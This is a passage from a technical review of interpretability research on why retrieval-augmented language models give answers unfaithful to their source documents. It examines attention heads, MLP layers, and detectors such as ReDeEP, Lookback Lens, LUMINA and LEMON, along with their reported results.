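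Part of the difference in nearly every head probably arises because the score compares the same final state of the generated token with broad averages that differ little from head to head. Some may also arise because Sun and colleagues pooled the responses to RAGTruth's three kinds of task. If the model was unfaithful more often on one kind of task, and even faithful responses to that task resembled their sources less, nearly every head would show a difference even if it worked normally. Repeating the comparison within each task would test this.

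The Parametric Knowledge Score of the MLP layers was higher on average for unfaithful responses, and the difference was significant in the later layers. Sun and colleagues use the name "Knowledge FFNs" for the late MLP layers whose scores correlate most strongly with unfaithfulness, and conclude that these layers add too much stored knowledge when the model is unfaithful.

The late position is less informative than it seems, because the logit lens reveals little in earlier layers. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, applied it to prompts whose text contradicts a fact the model has memorised, with 500 prompts per condition. They measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the two competing answers after every layer. In all the model families they tested, the gap opened decisively only in the second half of the network, whichever answer won. A late shift in the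 predicted words is therefore to be expected whether the model follows the document or its memory.

#### Questions the model could answer without the document

Sun and colleagues tried to check the link with memory directly. They gave the model the queries that had produced faithful responses, but without the documents, and had GPT-4o judge which answers still matched. This picked out the cases where the model already knew the answer. These cases had higher External Context Scores in the copying heads and lower Parametric Knowledge Scores in the late MLP layers than the unfaithful responses did.

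They take this as support for their account, but it doesn't fit the name of the second score well. If the score measured how much stored knowledge the MLP layers supplied, one might expect it to be high when the model knew the answer. More likely, the document and the model's stored knowledge agreed, so the right word was already ahead before the late layers, which had little left to change.

A more useful check would be to run the unfaithful cases without their documents. If the model still answers "1998" when asked about Google, memory is a plausible source of the error. If it prefers the wrong answer only after seeing the document, the error more likely came from misreading it. This check works for questions but not for summaries, which need an article to summarise.

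### Noise in the heads and a tenfold boost to the MLP layers

Correlations can't show that copying heads or late MLP layers affect the answer, so Sun and colleagues intervened on both. They measured the effect on the faithful responses in RAGTruth using the negative log-likelihood loss, the average of $-\ln p$ over a response's tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token. If the probability of "approved" falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the loss for that token rises from 0.51 to 1.20.

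- **Heads.** The random attention scores that they gave the top 32 copying heads, and the neighbouring control heads, came from a standard normal distribution.
- **MLP layers.** They multiplied the output of the five late MLP layers most closely related to unfaithfulness by ten. As controls, they boosted the nearest MLP layers outside that group.

Both interventions changed the loss significantly more than their controls did. Sun and colleagues show the sizes of the changes in a chart but don't give the figures. They conclude that copying heads and late MLP layers have a causal relationship with unfaithful answers. They interpret their 77.5% result to mean that the larger problem on the copying side is that the model loses what the heads retrieved.

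The evidence about heads is more convincing than the evidence about MLPs. The control heads come from the same layers, and the result is consistent with the masking experiments, in which faithful responses depended on heads that copy. The MLP controls are a looser match. If the five chosen layers are adjacent and near the end of the model, the closest layers outside the group are mostly earlier ones, and a boost there passes through more of the model before it reaches the output.

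The size of the boost matters more. Suppose an MLP layer normally raises the logit of "rejected" by 0.3 relative to "approved", which multiplies the odds of "rejected" by about 1.35. Multiplying the layer's output by ten would raise the logit by 3 and multiply the odds by about 20, if the rest of the model did not react. Boosting five such layers at once compounds the effect. Turning up any strong component that far will make a model predict worse, so the experiment shows that these layers can do damage at an extreme strength. It does not show whether they do damage at the strengths that occur when the model writes an unfaithful answer without intervention, where the average difference in score was small.

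Both interventions also rely on loss on faithful responses. This identifies the components that support the right words, but not what they do when the model gets a word wrong. Adding noise to the copying heads makes "approved" less likely in a correct summary, but those heads may have been copying as usual in the summary that said "rejected". The loss is also averaged over every token, including words such as "the" and "of", so a rise can reflect reduced fluency as well as less use of the document.

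A better matched experiment would start from the unfaithful responses. The researcher would stop just before the wrong word, reduce the output of the late MLP layers or strengthen the copying heads by a modest amount, and record whether "approved" becomes more likely than "rejected". Making each change alone and then both together would distinguish the cases in the Google example. AARF, ReDeEP's companion method for correcting answers, adjusts the components in these directions during generation, so it comes somewhat closer to this test.

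### Documents that contradict the model's memory

Researchers have studied more directly whether a model relies on the document or its stored knowledge by giving it text that contradicts a fact it learned in training. Each question then has two known answers, one from each source, so researchers don't have to infer where a word came from using a divergence.

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested whether models answer from the prompt or from memory. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland, so the model can answer "London" from the prompt or "Warsaw" from memory. Pairing 248 countries with every other country's capital gave 62,992 prompts, which they ran on Pythia and GPT-2, two families of small open models. The more often a country appeared in Pythia's training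 text, the more often the model answered from memory. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, also answered from memory more often.

They then looked for the heads responsible. For each head, they calculated its direct contribution to the logit of "London" and subtracted its direct contribution to the logit of "Warsaw". A head with a consistently positive difference is an in-context head, and one with a consistently negative difference is a memory head. Unlike the Parametric Knowledge Score, this measure is signed. The same subtraction would work on the output of an MLP layer.

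In Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 heads, the strongest memory head was head 7 of layer 15. Yu and colleagues multiplied its value vectors by −0.7 and changed nothing else. Across all prompts, the share of answers taken from the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share from memory fell from 43% to 4%.

Multiplying the head's output by −0.7 reverses its effect, whereas multiplying by zero would switch it off. A head that usually added 2 to the logit of "Warsaw" would now subtract 1.4. The experiment shows that a single head can control the outcome, but because reversing a head is a stronger intervention than removing it, the result is weaker evidence of the head's normal importance.

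Moving the model in the other direction was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of answers from memory to only 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the MLP layers may be involved in recall and that adjusting attention may not be enough. Strengthening the in-context head raised the share of answers from the prompt by only about 12 points. Yu and colleagues identify this head as number 14 in layer 19 in their main results but as number 12 in an appendix, so anyone repeating the work should run the attribution again instead of relying on the label.

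The memory head seems to promote geographic words rather than memorised answers in general. Its OV circuit mainly promotes words related to geography, which include the memorised answer when the question is about capitals. When Yu and colleagues applied the same factor to CounterFact, a set of altered facts on many subjects, the model gave fewer answers from the prompt, fewer from memory, and more that were neither.

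*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) describes memory heads and context heads in the later layers, and locates the conflict between memory and the prompt at the point where the two flows of information merge. It finds these heads by path patching, which replaces what one component passes to another along a chosen route and measures the effect on the answer. Removing the context heads increased the use of memory by 44.0% on average, and removing the memory heads increased the use of the prompt by 38.5%. The paper reports that the method also works with other models, relations and prompt formats.

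### Heads that favour the document in one prompt and memory in another

The conflicts in those experiments are mostly single false sentences. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared them with longer, coherent passages that argue for the false answer. They worked mainly with Gemma-2b and the capitals task. They found the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the document's answer in the short prompts, then tested the model on the long passages with the same heads removed. The table gives the change in probability after each removal.

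| Head removed | Document's answer, short conflict | Document's answer, long passage | Memorised answer, short conflict | Memorised answer, long passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

The last two heads reversed. With the short conflict, removing them helped the document's answer, and with the long passage it helped the memorised one. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads". By the usage of Yu and colleagues they would be memory heads in the short prompts, since removing them favours the document.)

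Li and colleagues conclude that one head can contribute to both memorised answers and answers copied from the context, and that its role depends on what earlier layers have written into the residual stream. This could happen if the head's OV circuit copies whatever is stored at the position the head attends to. When the head attends to "Poland", where earlier layers have already written "Warsaw", it passes on the memorised answer. When a long passage mentions London repeatedly, the same head, with the same weights, may attend to "London" and pass on that instead.

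In a second experiment, they set the output of each layer's MLP, its attention, or both to zero, and recorded the change in the probability of the memorised answer under three conditions: no conflict, a short conflict and a long passage. Of the 26 layers, removing the MLP raised that probability under all three conditions in only one, and removing the attention did so in six. Removing both did not do so in any layer.

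This second result is weaker evidence for changing roles. Removing nearly any module lowered the probability of the memorised answer when there was no conflict, and raised it with the long passage. The model strongly preferred the memorised answer in the first condition and the document's answer in the second, so the same pattern would appear if zeroing a module simply made the model less certain of its preferred answer. This kind of general damage doesn't explain the table as easily, because two of the heads kept their effect with the long passage while the effects of the other two reversed.

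Li and colleagues also removed several helpful components together. With the long passages, the probability of the memorised answer rose from 0.03 in the intact model to 0.12 after removing the best component and 0.24 after removing the best three, but was only 0.14 after removing the best ten. Removing ten presumably had less effect than removing three because changing early components alters the input of later ones.

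#### The effect of phrasing and filler

Whether a model answers from the document or from memory also depends heavily on the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, and added five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or founded a company. Larger models again tended to rely more on memory. But changing only the wording of the question moved the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points, which was the difference in Qwen3-14B between the question-and-answer format and a sentence that began "Of course".

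Unrelated text also had large effects. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29% to 93%. The same filler lowered that share by up to 28 percentage points in Qwen3 models and up to 39 in Ministral-3 models. A coherent passage that supported the false answer raised the share in every model, by a median of 19 points.

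Post-training also changed how often models answered from memory, but not in a consistent direction. The Qwen3 chat models did so about 13 points less often on average than their base versions, while the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models did so about 21 points more often than theirs. Heads labeled as memory or context heads may therefore need to be checked again in a fine-tuned version, even where the list of retrieval heads carries over well.

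They first asked each model for the fact with no false statement in the prompt, a check worth using in other studies. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the book authors. When one of these models repeats the false author from the prompt, it has no memorised answer to override. Without this check, a researcher could wrongly conclude that copying heads had overridden the model's stored knowledge.

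Conflicts of this kind also cover only some unfaithful answers. The document in these tests is deliberately false, the evidence is usually a sentence or a short passage, and the model has memorised a different answer. When a model summarises a news article and changes "approved" to "rejected", it may have no memorised facts about the event, because the article may be newer than the model.

### Where the division between heads and MLP layers holds

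ReDeEP attributes the use of the document to attention heads and the use of stored knowledge to MLP layers. The first half of this account has good support in one respect, because the retrieval heads models need for looking things up are mostly not the ones they need for recalling common facts. Gema and colleagues found that masking the LOCOS heads destroyed lookup but barely affected answers to popular factual questions, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct performed only slightly worse on questions without a document when its retrieval heads were off.

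*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compares the heads that matter most for recalling facts with those that matter most for understanding a text. Its models include some with state-space layers, which process text without attention. The two kinds of task activated different heads in every model except Mamba-1.4B, and the top heads for recall were more consistent from task to task than those for reading. The study compares lists of heads and judges some results by inspecting plots, so it shows that different heads matter for the two kinds of task but not what each group writes.

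The division also fails because some attention heads matter for recall. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) used an attribution method to sort heads into two groups. In-context heads process the instructions and retrieve relevant information from the text, and parametric heads store knowledge about how entities are related. Unlike Li and colleagues, they describe the groups as distinct. Their presentation of the work reports that retrieval heads can reliably distinguish answers taken from the text from answers recalled from memory. The two studies differ on whether one head can draw on both sources, but they agree that stored facts can reach the answer through attention.

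The memory head described by Yu and colleagues can attend to the source document while delivering stored knowledge. Their account builds on earlier work in which attention heads extract a fact from the token that names its subject. Earlier layers, including MLP layers, add what the model knows about Poland to the token "Poland", and the head carries "Warsaw" from there to the position of the answer. If that "Poland" token is in the source document, the External Context Score would count the head's attention to it as use of the source. Masking this head would make the model more faithful to the source, whereas masking a copying head makes it less faithful.

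The MLP half of the division has a similar weakness. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) tests which components of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct respond to the document by removing the sentence most relevant to the answer and measuring, again by Jensen-Shannon divergence, how much the output of each head and MLP layer changes. The heads that changed most were mainly in the higher layers, as expected, but the middle and higher MLP layers also changed significantly. An MLP layer whose output depends on a sentence in the document isn't just retrieving facts learned in training. It may be converting what the heads copied into the right word, such as "Eiffel Tower" into "France" when the question asks for a country.

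That removal test could correct the Parametric Knowledge Score. If a late MLP layer shifts the prediction towards "rejected" equally strongly with and without the sentence about the approval, the shift probably comes from the model's weights or from other parts of the prompt. If the shift disappears when the sentence is removed, the layer was responding to the document but mishandled it.

When Sun and colleagues tuned the token-level version of their detector on Llama-3-8B, the best setting used 30 of the model's 32 MLP layers, although a version that works on longer passages used only five. If the shifts in nearly every layer help to flag unfaithful answers, the detector's score may partly reflect how unsettled the model's prediction is, whether the competing words come from its memory or from the document.

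## Building a detector from attention to the document

A detector only needs a signal that differs between faithful and unfaithful text, whatever caused the error. Lookback Lens (Chuang et al., 2024) uses only attention weights. ReDeEP (Sun et al.) combines attention to the document with the changes that MLP layers make to the prediction. Both detectors do clearly better than chance, but neither result shows that copying heads had failed.

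### The lookback ratio

For each head and each generated token, the lookback ratio compares the head's attention to the source with its attention to the answer so far. If the head gives a total of $S$ to the $N$ source tokens and a total of $G$ to the $m$ tokens already generated, the ratio is

$$\text{LR} = \frac{S/N}{S/N + G/m}$$

The ratio is near 1 when the average source token gets far more attention than the average answer token, and near 0 in the reverse case.

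Suppose the model is writing the eleventh token of an answer about a 500-token document. A head gives 0.5 of its attention to the document, 0.2 to the ten answer tokens and the rest to the instructions. The average source token gets 0.001 and the average answer token gets 0.02, so the ratio is 0.001/0.021, or about 0.05. If the document had only 100 tokens and the head divided its attention in the same way, the ratio would be 0.005/0.025, or 0.2, which is about four times as high only because the document is shorter.

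The lookback ratio also depends on the length of the answer. With the 500-token document and 100 answer tokens instead of ten, the same division of attention gives a ratio of 0.33. A head that divides its attention the same way throughout a long answer will therefore have a rising lookback ratio.

Chuang and colleagues' formula also counts everything before the answer as source, including the first token of the input, where idle heads tend to put most of their attention. A head that gives 0.99 of its attention to the first token of a 500-token input and 0.01 to ten answer tokens has a ratio of about 0.66. The head that gave half its attention to the document had a ratio of only 0.05, so the ratio can't distinguish an idle head from a working one.

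### Training the classifier

Chuang and colleagues trained Lookback Lens on errors that LLaMA-2-7B-Chat had made unaided, as follows.

1. They started from the 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers described earlier. Each question had come with three documents, of which only the middle one held the answer, and responses could be up to 256 tokens long.
2. They had GPT-4o compare each response with its source, explain its verdict and list the exact phrases that the source did not support.
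3. For every generated token, they calculated the lookback ratio of all 1,024 heads.
4. They averaged the 1,024 ratios over each span of text, faithful or unfaithful, to get one vector $\bar{v}$ per span.
5. They fitted a logistic regression, which gives each head a weight and estimates the probability that a span is faithful:

$$P(\text{faithful}) = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{v} + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only two heads, with weights of 6 and −4, and $b = 0$. A span with ratios of 0.3 and 0.2 would get $\sigma(1.8 - 0.8)$, or 0.73. A span with ratios of 0.1 and 0.3 would get $\sigma(0.6 - 1.2)$, or 0.35, and the classifier would probably flag it.

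The researchers avoided the HaluEval dataset because GPT-3.5 had written its unfaithful examples on request, while people had written the faithful ones. A classifier trained on it might learn to distinguish GPT-3.5's writing from human writing instead of detecting unfaithfulness. They also thought that a model's attention weights mean more when the model wrote the text. Labelling all 3,655 responses cost about $28, so repeating the procedure on a newer model is cheap.

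A majority of annotators agreed with GPT-4o's verdict on 47 of 50 answers, about the same rate as for summaries. The annotators judged its verdict on the whole response, so their agreement is weaker evidence that it marked the right words.

### Results on new tasks

Chuang and colleagues measured the classifier by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen faithful span above a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Their scale runs from 0 to 100, and guessing gives 50. The table shows the results of training on questions and testing on summaries, and the reverse. "Marked spans" are the phrases GPT-4o had already picked out as unfaithful, along with faithful stretches of text. "Windows" are all runs of eight consecutive tokens, which count as unfaithful if they overlap one of the phrases GPT-4o picked out.

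| Detector | Marked spans, questions to summaries | Marked spans, summaries to questions | Windows, questions to summaries | Windows, summaries to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 85.3 | 82.0 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| Classifier on hidden states, layer 28 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 57.7 | 58.8 |
| Entailment model trained on the same data | 55.1 | 71.0 | 53.0 | 64.9 |
| Entailment model trained on 731,000 examples | 76.6 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 61.8 |

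The hidden-state classifier uses the model's residual stream instead of its attention weights, and the entailment models predict from the text alone whether the source supports a statement. On marked spans, Lookback Lens and the hidden-state classifier each score higher in one direction, so neither is clearly better. Lookback Lens is clearly better on windows, although its score of 66 is modest.

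Testing on windows is more realistic, because nobody marks the suspicious phrases beforehand when a detector is in use. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 windows are unfaithful, and that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal spread. A detector with an AUROC of 66 that wrongly flags 20% of the faithful windows would catch about 40 of the unfaithful ones and raise 180 false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 85 would catch about 73.

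Chuang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to windows that mix faithful and unfaithful text. The test on marked spans may also have been too easy because of how they built the examples. Their faithful examples were the text before the first marked phrase, the text after the last one, and whole responses with nothing marked. These tend to be long stretches with many words such as "the" and "of", while the unfaithful examples are short phrases, often names or figures. A classifier could use that difference without learning much about faithfulness. Windows of equal length remove most of the difference.

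The scores within a single task may also be inflated. The layer-28 classifier scored 95 to 97 on held-out windows from the task it was trained on, compared with 83 to 91 on marked spans, although windows should be harder. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight tokens, so if windows from one response ended up in both the training and test halves, the classifier could have scored well by recognising near-copies. In a replication, splitting the data by source document would prevent this.

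#### From the 7B model to the 13B model

Chuang and colleagues also applied the classifier from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat to LLaMA-2-13B-Chat without retraining it. The larger model has 1,600 heads, none of which obviously corresponds to a particular head in the smaller one. So they ran both models on the 7B model's responses and fitted a linear regression that predicts each 7B head's ratio from the 13B ratios. The classifier could then take the predicted ratios as input.

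On marked spans from a new task, the transferred classifier scored 73.5 and 78.2, while one trained on the 13B model scored 84.0 and 84.3. The gap was smaller on windows, at 58.8 and 60.5 against 60.4 and 60.8, but there even the classifier trained on the 13B model scored low. The two models belong to the same family, and the mapping needs text that both have processed.

### What the weights show about the heads

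If the classifier relied on inactivity in a few retrieval heads, those heads alone should be enough to detect errors. Chuang and colleagues retrained the classifier on subsets of heads, chosen by their weights in the full version, and repeated the marked-span test.

| Heads used | Questions to summaries | Summaries to questions |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| 10 with the largest weights, either sign | 71.2 | 79.2 |
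| 50 with the largest weights, either sign | 82.3 | 80.3 |
| 100 with the largest weights, either sign | 82.8 | 81.1 |
| 50 with the most positive weights | 74.9 | 70.3 |
| 50 with the most negative weights | 67.5 | 70.2 |

A detector using ten heads does much worse than one using the full set in one direction and slightly worse in the other. Fifty heads recover most of the performance, and Wu and colleagues' threshold would pick out about fifty retrieval heads in a model of this size. The number of heads needed is therefore consistent with a detector that depends on retrieval heads.

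The signs of the classifier's weights are better evidence against it. A higher lookback ratio in a head with a positive weight makes the classifier more confident that the text is faithful, as one would expect of a head that copies from the document, while a higher ratio in a head with a negative weight makes it less confident. A detector that uses only the fifty heads with the most positive weights scores about 10 points lower than one that uses the fifty with the largest weights of either sign. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the positive heads keep the answer tied to the source, while the negative heads keep it consistent with itself and so need to attend to the answer. When the model invented the phrase "and in Germany in the 14th century" in one answer, the ratios of the top positive heads fell and those of the negative heads rose slightly.

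A head can also get a negative weight without having any such role. Suppose the ratios of heads A and B both rise as an answer gets longer, and A's also falls when the model makes something up. The regression can subtract B's ratio from A's to cancel the effect of length. B then gets a negative weight although its attention has nothing to do with errors. Comparing each head's weight with its retrieval and copying scores would be a direct test.

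The useful heads are also spread through the model. The 128 heads in layers 13 to 16 scored 81.2 and 78.2 on their own, and those in layers 17 to 20 did almost as well. The first four layers scored 69.6 and 64.0, and the last four 66.4 and 71.4. The classifier seems to depend on a broad pattern of attention, strongest in the middle layers, rather than a small set of retrieval heads.

### RAGTruth and ReDeEP's detector

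Sun and colleagues tested ReDeEP on RAGTruth, the collection of annotated answers, summaries and data descriptions that they had used for their correlations. For the data descriptions, a model writes about a business from a structured record. One record shows that a restaurant in Santa Barbara is closed on Mondays and has different opening hours on different days, but Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday. RAGTruth has no annotations for Llama-3-8B, so Sun and colleagues hired three annotators to label that model's responses.

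ReDeEP gives each token $t$ a score that rises with the Parametric Knowledge Score $\mathcal{P}$ of certain MLP layers and falls with the External Context Score $\mathcal{E}$ of certain copying heads:

$$\mathcal{H}_t = \alpha \sum_{l \in F} \mathcal{P}_t^{l} \; - \; \beta \sum_{(l,h) \in A} \mathcal{E}_t^{l,h}$$

$F$ is the set of chosen MLP layers and $A$ is the set of chosen heads. The score for a whole response is the average of its token scores. Sun and colleagues describe the method as a regression, but they set $\alpha$ to 1 throughout. They used RAGTruth's validation data to choose $\beta$ and the numbers of heads and layers.

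The chunk-level version splits the document and the response into passages. For each response passage, it finds the document passage that receives the most attention, then uses a separate text-embedding model to measure how similar the two are. The MLP half of the score is an average over the tokens of each passage. The table gives the AUROC on RAGTruth, now on a scale of 0 to 1, with the settings chosen for each model.

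| Model | Version | Heads | MLP layers | $\beta$ | ReDeEP | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Token | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.733 | 0.729 |
| Llama-2-7B | Chunk | 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.746 | 0.729 |
| Llama-2-13B | Token | 2 | 17 | 0.6 | 0.818 | 0.809 |
| Llama-2-13B | Chunk | 9 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3-8B | Token | 3 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.752 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3-8B | Chunk | 2 | 5 | 1.2 | 0.729 | 0.709 |

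The best competitor for Llama-2-7B was RAGAS, which has GPT-4o-mini break the response into short claims and check each one against the source. For the other two models, it was a classifier trained on hidden states. ReDeEP led these competitors by 0.02 or less on the Llama-2 models and by 0.04 on Llama-3-8B. The results table has no confidence intervals, so the smaller leads may be noise. The leads were larger on a second dataset, Dolly (AC), where ReDeEP's chunk-level version scored 0.795 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.711 for the best competitor.

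These figures can't be compared with those for Lookback Lens. Sun and colleagues did not use it as a baseline, and they scored whole responses with human labels, whereas Chuang and colleagues scored spans labelled by GPT-4o.

Most of the token-level detector's performance comes from its attention half, which alone scored 0.723, 0.804 and 0.734 on the three models. Adding the MLP half raised these scores by less than 0.02. The chosen setting for Llama-2-7B uses a single copying head, but this is weak evidence that the head is special, because the External Context Score differed between faithful and unfaithful responses for nearly every head in the model. The natural control is to replace the chosen heads with the same number of random ones and measure how far the AUROC falls.

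In the chunk-level version, the MLP half adds more, between 0.04 and 0.10. The attention half mainly measures text similarity, since attention only selects the passage and the embedding model does the comparison. Choosing the document passage by similarity alone would show how much attention contributes. Similarity is also a poor test for contradictions. For example, a summary that says the regulator "rejected" the Ebola vaccine is very close in wording to a passage that says the regulator approved it.

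### Detectors that choose no heads

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, object that ReDeEP requires someone to choose heads and layers for each model and dataset. The settings above support this, and on Dolly (AC) the best chunk-level setting for Llama-2-7B changed to seven heads and a $\beta$ of 1.6. *LUMINA* also objects that Sun and colleagues linked the two scores to errors without checking that the scores measure use of the document and use of stored knowledge.

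Their own detector replaces both scores. To measure use of the document, they run the model on the same partial answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones, and compare the two probability distributions for the next token. The distance they use is the maximum mean discrepancy. With their choice of settings it simplifies to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2$$

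where $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ are the averages of all the vocabulary's embedding vectors, each scaled to length one and weighted by its probability under the first or second run. Suppose the model is certain of "approved" with the article and of "rejected" with a random document. If the embeddings of the two words have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the distance is 0.4. If the document makes no difference, the distance is zero.

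This signal has an advantage over attention weights because it measures how changing the document affects the prediction. But it has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish a faithful use of the document from a misreading. If the model misread the article and wrote "rejected" where it would otherwise have written "approved", the distance would again be 0.4. A faithful word that the model would have guessed anyway scores zero.

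The second signal is how late in the network the eventual word becomes likely, as measured with the logit lens. Yeh and colleagues take a late rise in its probability as a sign that the model is adding stored knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues' results make this doubtful, since the decisive shift came in the second half of the network whether the model answered from the document or from memory.

To check their signals, Yeh and colleagues tested four predictions on four Llama and Mistral models, for example that the second signal should be higher when the model answers without documents. All four predictions held in every model, but the tests covered more than 65,000 tokens, so even a tiny difference would count as significant. In Mistral-7B, the test of whether summaries use the document more than answers to questions gave a $t$-statistic of 6.2. If the tokens divided evenly between the two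 groups, the difference is only about 0.05 standard deviations. On the same assumption, having a document at all had a much larger effect, roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

Yeh and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.9 on another benchmark, HalluRAG, for every model they tested, with gains of up to 13% over earlier detectors of this kind. They compare their detector with ReDeEP but not with Lookback Lens.

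### The lookback ratio on models it was not trained on

In *LEMON* (October 2026), Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues compared their detector with the lookback ratio on RAGTruth. LEMON is a neural network that takes attention weights and token probabilities as input. It is designed so that renumbering the heads within a layer doesn't change its output. The researchers trained each detector on five of six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and tested it on the sixth, using windows of eight tokens. The scores are averages over the six models and three tasks.

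| Detector | AUROC on an unseen model |
|---|---|
| Classifier on lookback ratios | 51.5 |
| The same, after matching heads between models | 57.1 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 51.4 |
| Probability of the generated tokens, no training | 59.8 |
| LEMON, better version | 69.4 |

The lookback ratio does no better than guessing here because the classifier assigns weights to heads by position, such as layer 30, head 13, and heads at the same position behave differently in different models. When Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B wrote the invented "Sunday" in the restaurant description, that head's ratio was close to its maximum in Llama and close to zero in Mistral. Across the 104 unfaithful words that Bar-Shalom and colleagues found the two models had in common, the head-by-head correlation between the models' lookback ratios averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19. Wu and colleagues found equally weak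 correlations between heads' retrieval scores in different model families.

Matching heads between models by their average ratios helped overall, but still performed worse than using token probabilities alone. Chuang and colleagues solved an easier problem with their regression, which linked two sizes of the same model and could be fitted to many shared responses. The matching procedure used only one unlabelled response from the new model at a time.

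The lookback-ratio classifier failed because it was transferred between models, not because the ratio is a poor signal. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also fitted a classifier on lookback ratios from the target model and compared it with LEMON, adapted on the same labelled examples. LEMON was ahead by 2.2 points with ten examples, and the two were about equal with more. The simpler lookback-ratio classifier therefore performs nearly as well for someone who needs a detector for one model and can label a modest number of its responses.

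These figures are uncertain because some of the labels may be wrong. RAGTruth's annotations covered three of the six models, and Qwen2.5-32B labelled the other three. The researchers audited 90 of the responses Qwen labelled and found that it tended to flag statements that the source supported. For example, it flagged a statement that a pizza restaurant was in Santa Barbara, although the source record gave that city. LEMON averaged about 73 on the three models with RAGTruth's labels and 66 on the others. Faulty labels could explain part of that gap, as could differences between the models.

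### What a high AUROC shows about cause

A high AUROC shows that a detector's features carry information about errors, but many parts of the model may carry that information. The hidden-state classifier, which has no access to attention weights, matched Lookback Lens on marked spans, so neither detector's score identifies the part of the model that went wrong.

The results for LEMON are a second reason for caution. Bar-Shalom and colleagues applied the detectors they had trained on RAGTruth to ten new combinations of model and dataset, in which the models answered general questions with no source document. LEMON averaged 67.7, almost the same as on RAGTruth, compared with 53.8 for token probability. The models' errors can't come from a failure to copy, because there was no document to copy from. At least some of what LEMON detects in attention weights must therefore be a more general sign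 of error, such as the model's uncertainty. LEMON is not the lookback ratio, but the result makes it harder to assume that a detector trained on document tasks responds to copying.

Length is the simplest alternative explanation for the lookback ratio's performance. To test it, a researcher can fit the same logistic regression to the length of the source, the length of the span, and the span's position in the answer. If this regression scored 75 on marked spans, most of the lookback classifier's lead over guessing would come from length and position rather than from what the heads were doing.

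A poor AUROC also doesn't show that a head is unimportant for faithful answers. Suppose a retrieval head attends to the right sentence in every answer, faithful or not, and the errors arise in later layers, as Sun and colleagues believe is common. The head's lookback ratio would be the same for faithful and unfaithful answers, so the classifier would give it no weight. Masking the head could still make the model answer unfaithfully, for example by recommending the beach.

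To connect the two kinds of evidence, a researcher could mask the heads with the largest positive weights, mask other heads from the same layers as a control, and count how many faithful answers become unfaithful in each case. This would test whether the heads that predict errors are also needed for faithful answers. Testing whether they also cause the errors the model makes without masking would require restoring their output in answers that went wrong, as described earlier.

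## Steering generation with the same signals

A program can use a detector's score to choose between possible continuations of an answer, or it can adjust the heads and MLP layers that the score is based on while the model writes. It can also run a copy of the model with its retrieval heads masked and push each of the model's predictions away from the copy's. Alternatively, a researcher can train the model to prefer its own responses to those of the masked copy. All four methods have improved open-weight models on at least some tasks that depend on a document. How much we can learn about the heads from each improvement depends on whether the method acts on them.

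### Choosing among sampled continuations

Chuang and colleagues used their classifier, Lookback Lens, to guide generation. The classifier can't choose between single words, because the model calculates its attention weights before it picks the next token, so every candidate word has the same lookback ratios. Differences appear only after the model has committed to a word and continued from it. The method therefore compares short passages:

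1. Sample eight continuations of the text so far, each eight tokens long.
2. Average every head's lookback ratio over each continuation.
3. Use the classifier to estimate the probability that each continuation is faithful.
4. Keep the continuation with the highest probability and discard the others.
5. Repeat until the answer ends.

They trained the classifier only on their labelled news summaries and applied it to LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on three tasks. GPT-4o judged summaries of 1,000 XSum articles. Answers to Natural Questions (NQ) counted as correct if they contained the correct string. On 50 questions from MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat, GPT-4o rated from 1 to 10 how faithful replies were to the earlier conversation.

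| Continuations chosen by | XSum, % faithful | NQ, % correct | MT-Bench, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No choice (greedy decoding) | 49.0 | 71.2 | 6.08 |
| Lookback Lens | 58.6 | 74.2 | 6.27 |
| Entailment model trained on 731,000 examples | 59.0 | 74.2 | 6.12 |
| Entailment model trained on the same data as Lookback Lens | 44.1 | 72.5 | 5.72 |
| Classifier on hidden states, layer 28 | 48.9 | 73.0 | 5.71 |

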